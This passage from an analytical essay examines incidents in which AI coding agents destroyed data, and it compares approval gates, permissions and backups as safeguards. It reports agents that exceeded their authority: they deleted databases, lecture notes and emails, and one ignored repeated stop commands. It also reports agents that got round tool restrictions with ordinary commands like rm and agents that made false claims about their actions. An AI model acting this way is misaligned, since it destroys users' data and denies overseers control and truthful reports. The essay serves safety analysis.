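
Withholding credentials from an agent doesn't prevent damage when a person carries out its bad advice. In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Amazon says only one incident involved AI, and that in it an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It doesn't say whether this was the six-hour outage.

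In the same statement, Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have. This reasonably explains the size of the outage and suggests restricting what both engineers and agents can do, but the advice evidently contributed to the error itself. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that an internal document first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone removed this before the meeting where staff discussed it.

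Meta had a related incident that month. According to The Information, an engineer used an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its advice on a company forum without the engineer's approval. Sensitive company and user data then became visible to employees who weren't authorised to see it. A forum post can't change access rights by itself, so somebody presumably followed the advice. Meta confirmed the incident but said "no user data was mishandled".

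Posting the advice would have looked harmless to a human approver. In the shop, the agent could similarly send an engineer a command that deletes the wrong table, and a gate on the agent's own actions would not cover the deletion when the engineer ran it. Such cases are probably underreported because a company can truthfully record them as human error.

### Copies outside the agent's reach

Lemkin, Crane and Grigorev all recovered their data after the agent or the control panel indicated that it was gone. Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters. AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of his lecture notes. Cross reports that Baude got the files back only because Dropbox kept earlier versions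 where the agent couldn't delete them.

These deletions turned out to be reversible, but mostly by luck. Grigorev hadn't tested his backups, and Crane didn't know for more than 30 hours whether Railway could recover anything. An engineer deciding whether to approve a deletion should count only copies that the agent can't delete and that someone has restored.

### Two collections of reports

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 incidents from two public databases. It sorts the failures into 12 types, such as "no timely intervention" and "no effective repair", and finds every type at both low and high autonomy. It concludes that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of failures but doesn't eliminate them.

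This is true partly because the types are broad. At low autonomy, "no effective repair" includes a chatbot that resumed making false accusations against a journalist three days after its maker had removed them. At high autonomy, it includes an agent that wiped a whole drive when it was supposed to clear one project's cache. Both failures were hard to repair, but the second would be much worse for a shop that needs to keep its orders.

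The autonomy levels also don't separate agents with a gate from agents without one. Wang and colleagues class a case as low autonomy if the user takes part in each contribution the agent makes. In high-autonomy cases, the user may do anything from approving the agent's proposals to reading a summary afterwards, so most approval gates fall in the high group. The study can't show whether gates reduce harm, and the databases don't record whether a gate existed.

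People seem to have less chance to stop failures when agents act alone. They saw a failure but had no real chance to stop it in 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%), compared with 6 of the 453 low-autonomy ones (1%). Wang and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion about how common such failures are in general.

The reports also list four ways an approval step fails: the agent skips it, it doesn't cover the operation that matters, the agent inherits the authority of the person it should have asked, or people approve without examining the request. The first three are faults in the software or the permissions, so reviewers couldn't fix them by reading requests more carefully.

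In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Only 158 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness. A report could have several causes.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The program that runs the agent's commands | 218 |
| The model | 168 |
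| The user's review | 105 |

Of the 105 reports in which user review was a cause, 80 involved automatic approval, where the user had told the agent to stop asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but the script it starts could delete anything the user can. Because the two counts add up to 111, six reports must have involved both problems.

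Problems with user review contributed to about a third of the reported incidents, and in most of those the user had no approval request to read. Cases where a user was shown a request but didn't read it carefully are hard to find in reports like these. The researchers see missing requests and inattention as connected, since people who face hundreds of uninformative requests tend to switch them off.

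Blocking commands by name also failed often. In 77 reports, the agent could bypass restrictions on its built-in tools with ordinary system commands, for example by running `rm` when the deletion tool was unavailable. Microsoft's rule against commands called `delete` has the same weakness.

Where the outcome was known, 40% of the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks involved damage that nobody could fully repair. The agent usually gave no warning. In 68% of the reports that described its reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it made false claims about what it had done.

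Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. The user reviews which files changed instead of guessing what a command will do. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still accept or reject the changes in the other 3. Such a review would have helped the developer with the test copy by listing 48,000 deleted files.

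### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports have no denominator: they count failures but not the occasions when an agent did the same thing safely. Zhong and colleagues blame automatic approval in 80 of 290 reports, or 28%, which makes it sound dangerous. But how dangerous it is depends on how many people use it. If *s* is its share of the reports and *u* its share of all sessions, then

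reports per session with automatic approval / reports per session without it = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] / [*u* / (1 − *u*)]

If 5% of sessions used automatic approval, those sessions would produce about seven times as many reports per session as the others. If 25% did, they would produce only about 1.1 times as many. Anthropic's figure for Claude Code sessions that start with the checks switched off is also a quarter, but it covers one product and a later period, so the true ratio could be quite different from 1.1. Still, the 28% alone is almost no evidence that automatic approval is worse.

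Incident reports also leave out disasters that were averted because an engineer refused to delete a database or a missing permission blocked the deletion. Grigorev's story includes a rare exception, because he noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the agent. He would probably never have written about it if the rest of the evening had gone well. Leaving out the cases that people stopped makes human reviewers look worse than they are.

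The databases are incomplete even for public incidents. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had not selected and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of the total. They also warn that public records may overrepresent severe cases, consumer products and English-language news.

Many reports rest on one party's word, and that party often has something to protect or sell. Crane was angry with Railway, Railway wanted to keep its customers, and Amazon sells Kiro. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells data security. The reports may still be true, and we can be fairly confident where Crane and Railway agree, as they do about the token and the command. But a count of reports is much weaker evidence than one incident that both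 sides have described.

### Permission and attention

Incidents like the one at PocketOS make approval gates look very effective, because readers know which command destroyed the data and can easily imagine refusing it. A reviewer would have seen the request before the damage, perhaps as the fiftieth of the day, with a plausible reason attached. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

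The table compares what would have prevented each loss.

| Incident | Restriction that would have prevented it | What an approver would have had to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | No access from development to live data | The command would change the live database |
| Kiro | No right to delete the environment | Recreating the environment would interrupt the service |
| PocketOS | A token that could only manage web addresses | The volume's code belonged to production |
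| 48,000 files | No right to write outside the test copy | Links in the copy led to the real files |
| Grigorev | Deletion protection that the agent couldn't remove | The agent had replaced Terraform's record |
| Amazon's website | Limits on how far one engineer's change could spread | The wiki was out of date |

The restrictions in the middle column work even if no one is paying attention. Suppose 100 companies each lose a database because their agent could delete it without asking. If they had all required approval and their engineers had reviewed requests as well as Anthropic's testers, about 14 of the databases would have survived. If none of the agents had been able to delete a database, all 100 would have survived. The incidents are therefore good evidence for withholding permission, but they provide little evidence about how well people review requests.

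A person watching an agent also needs a way to stop it. Wang and colleagues describe an alignment director at Meta who watched an agent begin to delete the emails in her inbox. She used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

Permissions can fail too. Someone gave Kiro's operator too broad a role, and Crane stored a token without knowing what it could do. Withholding permission also means a person has to do the deletion, as AWS requires of its customers, and that person may be following bad advice. But an engineer has to think carefully about a permission only once, at a time they choose, whereas an approval gate requires careful attention at every request. A permission is also much easier to test. Crane could have created an empty volume in the production environment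 and tried to delete it with the web-address token. The deletion would have succeeded, showing him within a minute that the token was dangerous.
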